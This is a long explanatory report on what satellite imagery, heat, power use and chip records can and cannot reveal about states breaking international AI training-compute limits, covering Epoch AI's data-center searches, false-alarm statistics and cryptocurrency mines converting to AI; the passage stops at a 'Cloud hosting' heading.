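# What the physical signs of a data center can and cannot show about prohibited AI training

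## What an outside observer has to establish

Several proposals for international AI agreements would cap how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. A state that joined one would want to know whether the others were complying. It could learn some of this without their help, from heat, electricity use, grid connections, chip shipping records, and satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment. In arms control, a state's own ways of observing another state are called "national technical means", and Washington and Moscow relied on them for decades to check nuclear treaties. For AI, they reveal large computing sites and give a rough idea of their size. They reveal much less about what the computers are doing, so an observer can easily mistake a lawful site for an unlawful one.

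### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine what output it gives for an input. Training is the computation that creates or changes these parameters. The developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters along the way. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Both can use the same hardware, mostly specialized AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, and at scale both take place in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling needed to run them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

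A training limit caps the number of arithmetic operations that one training run may use. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months.

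A limit on the total number of operations used in training (FLOP) is appealing because a developer can calculate the total before the run starts, and an outsider can at least estimate the number of chips, one of the factors in that total. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, grant that no single metric is perfect but consider FLOP relatively straightforward; the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25. The main weakness of a FLOP limit is that algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If that rate held, after three years a cap of 10^24 would permit models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the outset. To hold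 capability steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and progressively smaller data centers would be able to exceed it.

### A forbidden building and a forbidden run

Wasil and colleagues distinguish between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, both of which an agreement can prohibit. A data center may be unauthorized because it is too large, is in the wrong place, or has chips with faster connections than the agreement allows. Even in a permitted data center, a training run is unauthorized if it exceeds the FLOP cap, lacks a license, or uses a prohibited method.

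Physical signs are far better at revealing a forbidden data center than a forbidden training run. The survey by Wasil and colleagues lists remote sensing as a way to find undeclared data centers and chip factories. Measurements of energy use could in principle help detect both kinds of violation, since energy converts roughly into operations, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that detecting a forbidden run may take more precise ones. They also suggest that a surge in chip imports far beyond the needs of a region's known sites would indicate a violation. That inference seems too strong, because a company stocking up for a building still under construction would produce the same surge. For forbidden runs, they conclude that national technical means have limited power to identify violations at the level of software. Even inspectors inside the building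 would probably need chips that log their own activity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between declared and undeclared computing. A declared site is a data center that its state has reported under the agreement. Observers have to establish whether its use matches the report, but they don't need satellite images to find it. For undeclared computing, they have to make sure that no large collection of chips is missing from the reports. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, built on security features in the chips, devices attached to them, and people (whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work). It includes satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

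### The chain of questions

An outside analyst has to answer six questions before concluding that a state has broken a training limit. Each question requires its own evidence, and in each case some lawful situation could produce much the same evidence.

| Question | Outside evidence that bears on it | A lawful situation that can look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a data center? | Satellite images of the building, cooling units and substation | A factory with heavy cooling |
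| Does it hold AI chips? | Customs and sales records, size of the power connection | A cryptocurrency mine, or a cloud host with ordinary servers |
| Are the chips running? | Heat, electricity drawn from the grid | Tests of power and cooling before the chips go in |
| Are they training? | Fine-grained measurements of power draw | Inference for customers |
| Is the run above the limit? | Estimated capacity multiplied by running time | Many separate runs, each below the limit |
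| Whose run is it? | Ownership records, company documents | A foreign tenant renting the chips |

Strong evidence on one question does not answer the next. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e and gives it as the size above which satellites detect data centers reliably. If the images of a 10-megawatt site are clear, the shipping records show AI chips going in, and the cooling plant gives off heat all year, an analyst can be nearly certain that the site is a data center full of working AI chips. By the arithmetic above, those chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Those operations could have gone into one enormous training run, into well over a hundred runs that each stayed below 10^24, or into answering chatbot questions with no training at all. The yearly electricity bill might be much the same in all three cases.

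Doubts also accumulate along the chain. An analyst who is 95% sure of each of the six answers, given all the answers before it, is only 74% sure that all six are right (0.95 to the sixth power). On most sites, the analyst will be much more than 95% sure of the early answers and much less sure of the answer about training.

Outside evidence is better at ruling out a violation than at proving one. A site's computing capacity multiplied by time gives an upper limit on what its chips can have computed, whatever they were doing. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If an analyst could establish that a site held no more than 16 H100s and was not sharing a run with other sites, they could rule out a violation of a 10^24 FLOP limit without learning whether the chips were training. This method does not work for a large site, which has enough capacity to exceed the limit.

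An outside observer also has to establish whose training run it is. Sales records can link most chips to an owner, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, though not necessarily to a building, and the owner need not be the user. Because companies rent computing power across borders, the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A run on one state's territory may therefore belong to another state's company, and accusing the host state would then blame the wrong party.

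An outside observer has less to establish when a rule forbids the data center itself. If the rule limits the number of chips in one place, the analyst only has to establish that the chips are there, whatever they compute. Drafters who expect to depend on outside evidence therefore have good reason to prefer such rules, provided the forbidden building is large enough to see.

### Limits in force and limits on paper

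As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits AI training. In September, the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Within a week, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the two still disagreed. Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The meeting did produce an understanding, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent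 described afterwards, that humans should be involved in any major military action. Because that understanding concerns how AI is used, observing a data center from outside would not help verify compliance.

Limits on AI training that would require such evidence exist only in drafts. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published a full treaty text. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These thresholds are low enough that it would have been illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also bar any concentration of more than 16 H100e, about half a million dollars' worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored sites.

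Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply one kilowatt per chip, so 16 chips draw about as much power as a few homes with their heating on. That is about 1/600 of the power draw at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The facility rule therefore leaves an observer fewer questions to answer but applies to buildings with almost no outward signs. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to locate chips by many routes at once, including supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more generally that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, watching known sites and tracking new chips remain feasible, but finding hidden capacity becomes intractable.

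"Plan A", which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a scenario with policy supplements, not a treaty text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centers that each side may audit. A ceiling on AI capabilities then rises at the same rate for both countries. The group estimates that the two states could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Outside evidence matters most at the start of the plan, when neither side yet has auditors in the other's buildings. After that, they rely on monitoring equipment inside the data centers to answer questions about training.

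Both plans assume that dangerous training needs a great deal of hardware. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power, and wondered whether clusters too small for Plan A to monitor might already be enough for dangerous training. The disclosure makes a high cap harder to defend, though it does not settle that question.

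Other proposals would slow AI development without limiting FLOP, and outside observers would have little to contribute to them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The physical signs of a data center don't reveal a model's loss. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies shift chips from research on new capabilities to other work and prove it with logs of every workload. In one illustration, the share of chips used for that research falls from 66% to 20%. A company could comply fully while its buildings, its chips and perhaps even its power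 consumption stayed the same.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when an observer flags a compliant site as breaking the agreement. Three further quantities describe how often this happens, and people regularly confuse them. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 kitchens have smoke detectors and one evening one of the kitchens is on fire. The detector there goes off, and burnt toast sets off 20 of the other 999.

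- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless kitchens in which the alarm sounds: 20 out of 999, or 2%. For an agreement, it is the share of compliant sites, or of observations of them, that get flagged.
- The **share of alarms that are false** is 20 out of 21, or 95%. For an agreement, it is the fraction of all flagged sites that are in fact compliant.
- The **base rate** is the share of kitchens on fire, 1 in 1,000. For an agreement, it is the share of all watched sites that are really in violation.

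With the numbers above, a flagged site is 5% likely to be in violation, even though the method wrongly flags only 2% of compliant sites. A minister who hears the 2% figure may well conclude that a flagged site is 98% likely to be guilty. This error grows as real violations become rarer.

A false finding of prohibited training at a data center could end the agreement. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A state that wrongly believes its rival is cheating has the same reason to leave the agreement as one that is right. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume from the beginning that the other is hiding chips, which they think "could undermine the whole agreement". They also expect leaders to weigh the danger of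 a secret project abroad against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. In that situation, an ambiguous heat signature might be enough to make them abandon the treaty.

The AI Futures Project plans for the possibility that a deal will collapse. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A is that the deal falls apart, as arms-control agreements have before. Russia and the United States let the New START nuclear treaty expire in 2026, three years after it was suspended amid tensions over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Both ended for political reasons rather than because anyone misread a satellite image. A training limit between similar rivals would face the same political strains, and the suspected sites would also look much alike whether or not they complied.

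## Finding data centers in satellite images

Satellites photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every few days, but nobody examines every picture, and from above a data center looks much like other large flat-roofed buildings. The best-documented public search is by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps an open database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the search usually begins with a hint about where to look rather than with a satellite image.

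### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organizations' databases, and its own older list of computing clusters. It first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Sometimes it finds one site while looking for another. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

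A lead often gives only a town or county, so the researchers search the area by eye, using Google Earth and images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose pictures are free and frequent. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers ten meters of ground, which is too coarse to show equipment but fine enough to show when fields or woods turn into bare earth and, months later, when roofs go on. In Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. A closer view showed buildings that could have been data centers, and they matched an Amazon data center that the researchers had already identified in Indiana. If searching by eye fails, the researchers use AI tools to look for documents, such as building permits, that give a more precise address.

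They need expensive images only at that point. At 30 centimeters per pixel or finer, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit, the first step in estimating how much power the site uses. Epoch AI buys these images from vendors such as Airbus and Vantor, or pays to have a satellite take new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buying such images of a whole country to look for unknown buildings would cost far more than buying one of a known address.

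A series of images can also show roughly when a site starts up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began in three zones at once. The first building was structurally complete by February 2025. Epoch AI judged it operational that June because some of its cooling fans showed colored smears. Satellite cameras record different colors a split second apart, so a turning blade leaves a smear. In March 2026, water vapor hung over some of that building's cooling towers. Another building had its towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood above it. Epoch AI did not count that building as fully operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Such signs are good evidence that the cooling is running, but weaker evidence that the building is full of working chips, since operators also run the cooling to test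 it.

### What separates a data center from a warehouse

Epoch AI relies on three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Outdoor cooling units.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually around it or on the roof. It looks like rows of boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
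- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines that take over if the main power supply drops out. They appear as rectangular units lined up beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They have no fans on top, which helps to tell them from cooling units.
- **A substation.** This is the installation that converts high-voltage electricity from the grid for use on the site. In the United States it is usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. Even a site that starts out on its own power plant will almost always connect to the grid eventually.

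The combination of features matters because each one is common elsewhere. Factories have substations, and hospitals have chillers and backup generators. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists points out that a substation next to a large building may also serve neighboring buildings, and that a building of the right size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

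The size of a site affects how distinctive its cooling looks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment typical of data centers of three sizes with the equipment on ordinary buildings.

| Power of the data center | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
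| 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | Shops and offices of every kind |

A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. It is not conclusive, because 3% of a million smaller buildings would still be 30,000 buildings with a cooling tower, most of them ordinary. The data center stands out because it has so much cooling for its size, and an analyst needs a sharp image to judge that.

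None of the three features distinguishes AI chips from ordinary cloud servers or a cryptocurrency mine, though the amount of cooling gives a first indication. At Horinger, the same company cleared all three zones on the same day, but the northern zone, unlike the other two, lacks the cooling capacity that Epoch AI expects of AI work.

Data centers that burn gas for their own electricity also produce exhaust that satellites can detect. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the contiguous United States every hour, detected the exhaust from the gas plant that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. Each TEMPO pixel covers about nine square kilometers, and the plant is 1.5 kilometers from the data center, across the state line in Mississippi. The measurement shows that a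 gas plant is running, but an analyst needs other evidence to connect the plant to a data center.

### Sites the search misses

Some data centers lack visible cooling equipment, the most useful feature for identifying them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space. Until then, an analyst who dismisses every building without visible cooling will miss a good deal of capacity. One remedy, used in the Mississippi case, is to compare the building with known ones of the same company. This works for Amazon because it uses a standard design, but it would fail for an operator whose buildings nobody has seen before.

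Substations look different in different countries. In China, operators often put them inside a rectangular building, where only the outgoing cables identify them. The Federation of American Scientists also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to enclose them. Most of the visual rules come from American sites, so an analyst who applies them abroad without adjustment will probably miss lawful data centers and may be surprised to find them later.

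Size is a larger problem. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable at 10 MW, but that figure rests on a test of whether a program could recognize data centers that had already been identified. Epoch AI's figure reflects the experience of people who first had to learn that a site existed. A 30 MW data center may be easy to recognize in a good image and still go unnoticed for years because nobody had a reason to buy an image of the site.

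Errors also occur when the address is known. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which covers the very large sites run by the biggest technology companies, took addresses from vendors' records, matched them to building outlines on a public map, and checked each one by eye against aerial and satellite photographs. Standardized building designs and campus layouts made confirmation possible. Even so, an address sometimes pointed to another building on the campus, some photographs were out of date, and the newest sites did not appear at all. In a verification dispute, any of these faults could make an honest declaration look false.

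### How much capacity Epoch AI has located

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Together they had the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that this share had risen to 44% by September 2026, across 86 sites. In late November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one site if they lie within about ten kilometers of each other, so a site can be a whole campus.

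On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centers it had located held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the group infers the capacity of most sites from their cooling and the world total from chip sales.

Much of the other half falls outside the database by design, so its absence doesn't show that it is secret. Epoch AI works through the largest sites first and concentrates on the United States. With few exceptions, it includes only data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, which usually excludes older buildings refitted with AI chips. Coverage also tripled in ten months as the group expanded its research, as one would expect if most of the remaining sites had just not been researched yet. The 13 sites added since September raised the share by only two percentage points, which is consistent with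 the remainder being spread over many smaller sites. However, the world's stock of chips was growing at the same time, and the change is much smaller than the uncertainty in the share.

Ownership data supports the same conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when the database covered only 15% of capacity, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. So a known company could have supplied the address for most of the chips whose location was unknown.

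Most unlocated capacity is therefore uncatalogued rather than hidden. A concealed site would also be part of that unlocated capacity, so the coverage figure does not rule one out. But a large data center's absence from public databases is hardly evidence of bad faith. Under an agreement, the relevant comparison would be with the sites the state had declared.

### Announcements compared with images

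The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization with long experience of reading satellite images of nuclear sites, examined only two data centers. The study's author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, so the study applies Epoch AI's approach rather than testing it independently. Its main contribution is a date-by-date comparison of company statements and permits with what had been built.

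One of the sites is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. The Federation of American Scientists compared free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 with Khazna's press releases. In May 2024, the images showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing to suggest a data center. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image taken the day before was consistent with this. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame did not seem to be nearing completion until August. The Federation notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

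Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In November the roof was still being installed, and the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. An observer who relied on the original announcement would have counted 100 MW of computing in the Emirates more than a year too early. If the Emirates had been party to an agreement and had declared the site unfinished, the declaration would have seemed false to that observer.

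At the other site, Colossus in Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. Images are best for checks like this, where the objects are large and outdoors and a document states how many there should be. However, the photographs that revealed the extra turbines were taken from an airplane on a flight commissioned for the purpose, and a foreign observer could not count on permission for such a flight.

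According to the study, satellite images are well suited to following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without prior knowledge of their location. Epoch AI's experience partly supports this. Its researchers found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by eye, but only after a newspaper had reported their approximate location.

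### Automated detection

A program that could scan whole countries would reduce the dependence on leads. The measures of its performance would be recall (the share of real data centers it finds) and precision (the share of the buildings it flags that are data centers). As of early December 2026, no published study appears to give both figures for a search across open country. The Federation of American Scientists described automated detection as "primarily conceptual", citing the need for many training images and the difficulty of telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

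Joshua Clymer built a data center classifier in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample (100% recall) and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis. They don't give the classifier's precision, so it is unclear how many warehouses it would mistake for data centers.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on 18,756 satellite pictures of infrastructure from all seven continents. Each picture covers 600 by 600 meters at Sentinel-2's ten-meter resolution. The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6% for data centers, higher than for any other type of infrastructure except airports and train stations. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so at 77.6% neither can be below about 63%, even if the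 other is perfect. That is impressive for free images in which a chiller is smaller than a pixel or two.

The task was much easier than a search, though, because every picture was centered on a known piece of infrastructure and the model only had to decide which kind. Its options included substations, solar farms and storage tanks but no warehouses or factories. In a search of a whole region, buildings that look like data centers would vastly outnumber real ones. If a region had 500 data centers and 100,000 large warehouses and factories, a program that wrongly flagged just 1% of the warehouses and factories would produce 1,000 false detections, twice the number of real data centers. For now, such a program could at best propose candidates for a person to check. Guthrie and colleagues also took their labels from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, so some of the model's apparent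 errors may be errors in the map.

### Whether a large site can stay secret

Epoch AI argues that large data centers can be found because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without massive chillers, which are hard to hide. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the group, told 404 Media that cooling also helps the team estimate a site's power, and from that its computing capacity and cost (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

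The physics behind this argument is sound, but Epoch AI's record does not fully test it, because most of the sites in its database belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits, or at least did nothing to avoid the press. The Amazon and Microsoft sites that researchers found by chance in Ohio are better evidence, but they were in a business park where the researchers were already looking.

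Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written while both were at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on finding the buildings, for three reasons.

A training run can be spread across several data centers, as Google has already done with its Gemini models, so a monitoring system may have to cover sites with as few as 5,000 H100s. Such a site needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centers have more power than that. Scher and Thiergart believe that a well-resourced state could keep a site of this size secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule it out.

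Their second reason is that an agreement on AI is about AI chips, which most data centers don't have. In 2024, other kinds of computing used more than 80% of data centers' electricity. A search for buildings would also turn up hundreds or thousands of irrelevant sites, some of them running classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors. Their third reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so the start of the supply chain has far fewer places to watch than the end.

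Much of this disagreement arises because Epoch AI is describing campuses of hundreds of megawatts, while Scher and Thiergart are describing sites of six. Which size matters more depends on where an agreement caps training compute. At the 40% efficiency typical of a large training run, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, but less than six days to perform 10^24. A search for large campuses would therefore cover the places that could quickly exceed a cap of 10^26, but would miss thousands of buildings that could each exceed a cap of 10^24 within a week. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both construction and chips, but think that watching data centers may be enough where the parties have little reason to cheat, as under domestic regulation.

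## Telling AI sites from cryptocurrency mines, cloud hosting and scientific computing

An analyst who looks for large substations and heavy cooling will also find three kinds of site that a training limit is not aimed at. Cryptocurrency mines run machines that earn digital money. Cloud data centers host websites, databases and company software. Scientific computing centers simulate the weather, new materials and nuclear explosions. How serious it is to mistake one of them for an AI data center depends on how much its chips could add to a prohibited training run. Bitcoin mining chips could add nothing and ordinary servers very little, but a modern supercomputer could add as much as an AI data center with the same number of chips.

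### Cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin mining machines cannot train AI models because their chips can calculate only one formula. A machine applies this formula to a batch of recent transactions and an arbitrary number. Nobody can predict the result, and if it falls below a target, the miner earns new bitcoin. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again, many trillions of times a second. Some other cryptocurrencies have been mined with graphics chips, which can train AI models. An analyst who mistook a 700 MW Bitcoin mine with no AI chips for an AI data center would estimate that it held about 700,000 H100s, assuming roughly one kilowatt per chip.

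Many cryptocurrency mines could be mistaken for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites in the United States with an estimated 10,275 MW between them, or 75 MW each on average. That is slightly more than the 9,200 MW of American AI data centers that Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) identified for 2024 in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. The two figures rest on different methods, but they suggest that a megawatt of unexplained computing in the United States was at that time about as likely to belong to a mine as to an AI data center.

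Most of the outward differences between a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center arise because a mine can stop at any moment without much harm. Each machine works alone, and while it is off, its owner loses only the coins it might have earned. Miners therefore build cheaply. A typical mine is a set of long metal sheds or shipping containers, with large wall fans that draw outside air across the machines. It has few or no backup generators and needs only an ordinary internet connection. The chips in an AI data center cost far more and constantly exchange results during training, so the site has chillers or cooling towers, usually generators, and very fast connections between the machines.

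Sheds with fans in the walls are a fairly reliable sign of a mine, but a site without them may also be a mine, because some miners submerge their machines in tanks of cooling liquid and release the heat through outdoor units that look much like a data center's. Generators have become less useful for telling the two apart. According to Epoch AI, data center operators often install enough generators to cover peak power, but they sometimes install far fewer, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A site with few generators may therefore be a mine or one of the biggest AI data centers in the world. The internal network would show which it is, since nobody could train a large model over the connections inside a typical mine, but the roof hides it.

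Miners also switch off when electricity is expensive, which an observer can detect from outside. Riot Platforms (2026), which owns a large mine at Rockdale in Texas, reported $31.1 million in credits from Texas grid programs for pausing its machines in the first half of 2026, equal to 21% of what it spent on electricity for mining. A miner would have reason to pause even without such programs. In the second quarter, Riot spent about $46,000 on electricity for each bitcoin it mined, and the average coin brought in about $72,000. If electricity had cost 55% more, electricity alone would have used up the value of the coin.

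An AI data center has much less reason than a cryptocurrency mine to shut down when power is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networking in an AI data center cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Over five years of constant use, that is almost $600 per megawatt-hour consumed, several times what industrial customers usually pay for electricity. Leaving the chips idle would waste more money than it saved at all but the most extreme power prices.

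If a site drops to almost no power on evenings when electricity is expensive and is back at full power by morning, it is probably a mine. Steady operation is weaker evidence of AI, because a mine may run without a break for weeks when electricity is cheap. The mining company Riot earned twice as much in credits for cutting its power use in the first quarter as in the second, so an observer's chance of seeing a pause probably varies with the season. Some AI operators have also begun offering to use less power during grid shortages, which makes their sites harder to distinguish from mines.

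### The thermal image of Rockdale

Pauses like these should show up as changes in a site's heat. The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine at Rockdale, taken from orbit at a resolution of 3.5 meters. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards had distinct heat patterns, and SatVu says these made clear which parts of the site were active. An ordinary photograph would have shown the same equipment but given little indication of whether it was running.

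SatVu described its thermal image of a US cryptocurrency mine as showing activity in near real time, but the image was about two years old. The satellite, HotSat-1, most likely took it in 2023, before failing that December, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu did not name the mine. The article notes that Riot's 700 MW facility is in Rockdale but does not confirm that the image shows it.

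An analyst could not have identified the site as a mine from SatVu's description of the heat, because any busy data center has warm chillers and transformers. HAQAST (2025), a NASA team that applies satellite data to health and air quality, found that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings in thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite. SatVu's Thomas Cobti claimed in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that such images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure". That is a fair description of seeing which parts of a site are switched on, but the images do not show what the chips compute, because a megawatt of mining gives off as much heat as a megawatt of training.

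A series of thermal images would be more useful than a single one. Finding a site cold on several evenings of very high electricity prices and hot on the nights in between would be good evidence of mining. Such a series has become possible again. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SatVu launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, in Developments Today, reports that an image the company released in May showed an Indian refinery running below capacity. One satellite will miss many of the evenings that matter, since price spikes may last only a few hours. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to image a place 20 times a day.

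### Mines that become AI data centers

Even if an analyst labels a mine correctly, the label can go out of date, because mining companies have begun converting their sites to AI. These companies already have large grid connections, which AI developers may otherwise wait years for, and mining has become a poor business. Each bitcoin cost Riot about $91,000 to mine in the second quarter of 2026, including depreciation on its machines, and brought in $72,000.

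Riot's site at Rockdale is one of those changing. Wang (2026) reported in *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD for $1B* that the chipmaker AMD leased 25 MW there in January 2026 to host AI computers, and that the site has a 700 MW grid connection. Riot planned to refit existing buildings for the computers, according to cryptonewz (2026). By August, Riot had delivered all 25 MW and was building another 25 MW. It had also leased 191 MW to an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab", with about half due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

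In the summer of 2026, Rockdale was still mostly a cryptocurrency mine. AI tenants had signed up for 241 MW, about a third of its grid connection's capacity, but only 25 MW had been delivered, less than 4% of the connection's capacity. That 25 MW can power about 25,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. An analyst who still classified Rockdale as a mine would have missed this AI capacity, and one who classified the whole site as an AI data center would have overstated it about twentyfold or more.

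A smaller site in Michigan has changed faster. *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the owner leased out 20 MW in June 2026 and stopped mining on September 1. The owner expected the new tenant, an unnamed "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI chips), to be operating before the end of the year, and the lease may grow to 52 MW. In thermal images, such a site would go cold in September and warm up again around the turn of the year. A mine that closed and reopened when the price of bitcoin recovered would look much the same.

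The change is much easier to see when the operator puts up new buildings. In Pecos, Texas, Core Scientific is moving about 300 MW from mining to an AI campus planned for 1.5 GW, and has finished foundation work for the first data hall, according to crypto.news' *Core Scientific shifts Bitcoin mining site toward 1.5GW AI data center plan*. Riot's 191 MW will also go into a purpose-built data center, which Riot is building to the Tier 3 industry standard. Tier 3 requires enough spare power and cooling equipment for staff to service any part without a shutdown, so the site should have far more equipment outside than a mine does.

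A refit such as AMD's keeps the old building but will probably require better cooling, so new chillers beside an old mining shed would be a good reason to buy another image. The Michigan conversion was due to take about half a year from lease to operation, so an annual check of known mines could come months too late.

### Cloud hosting

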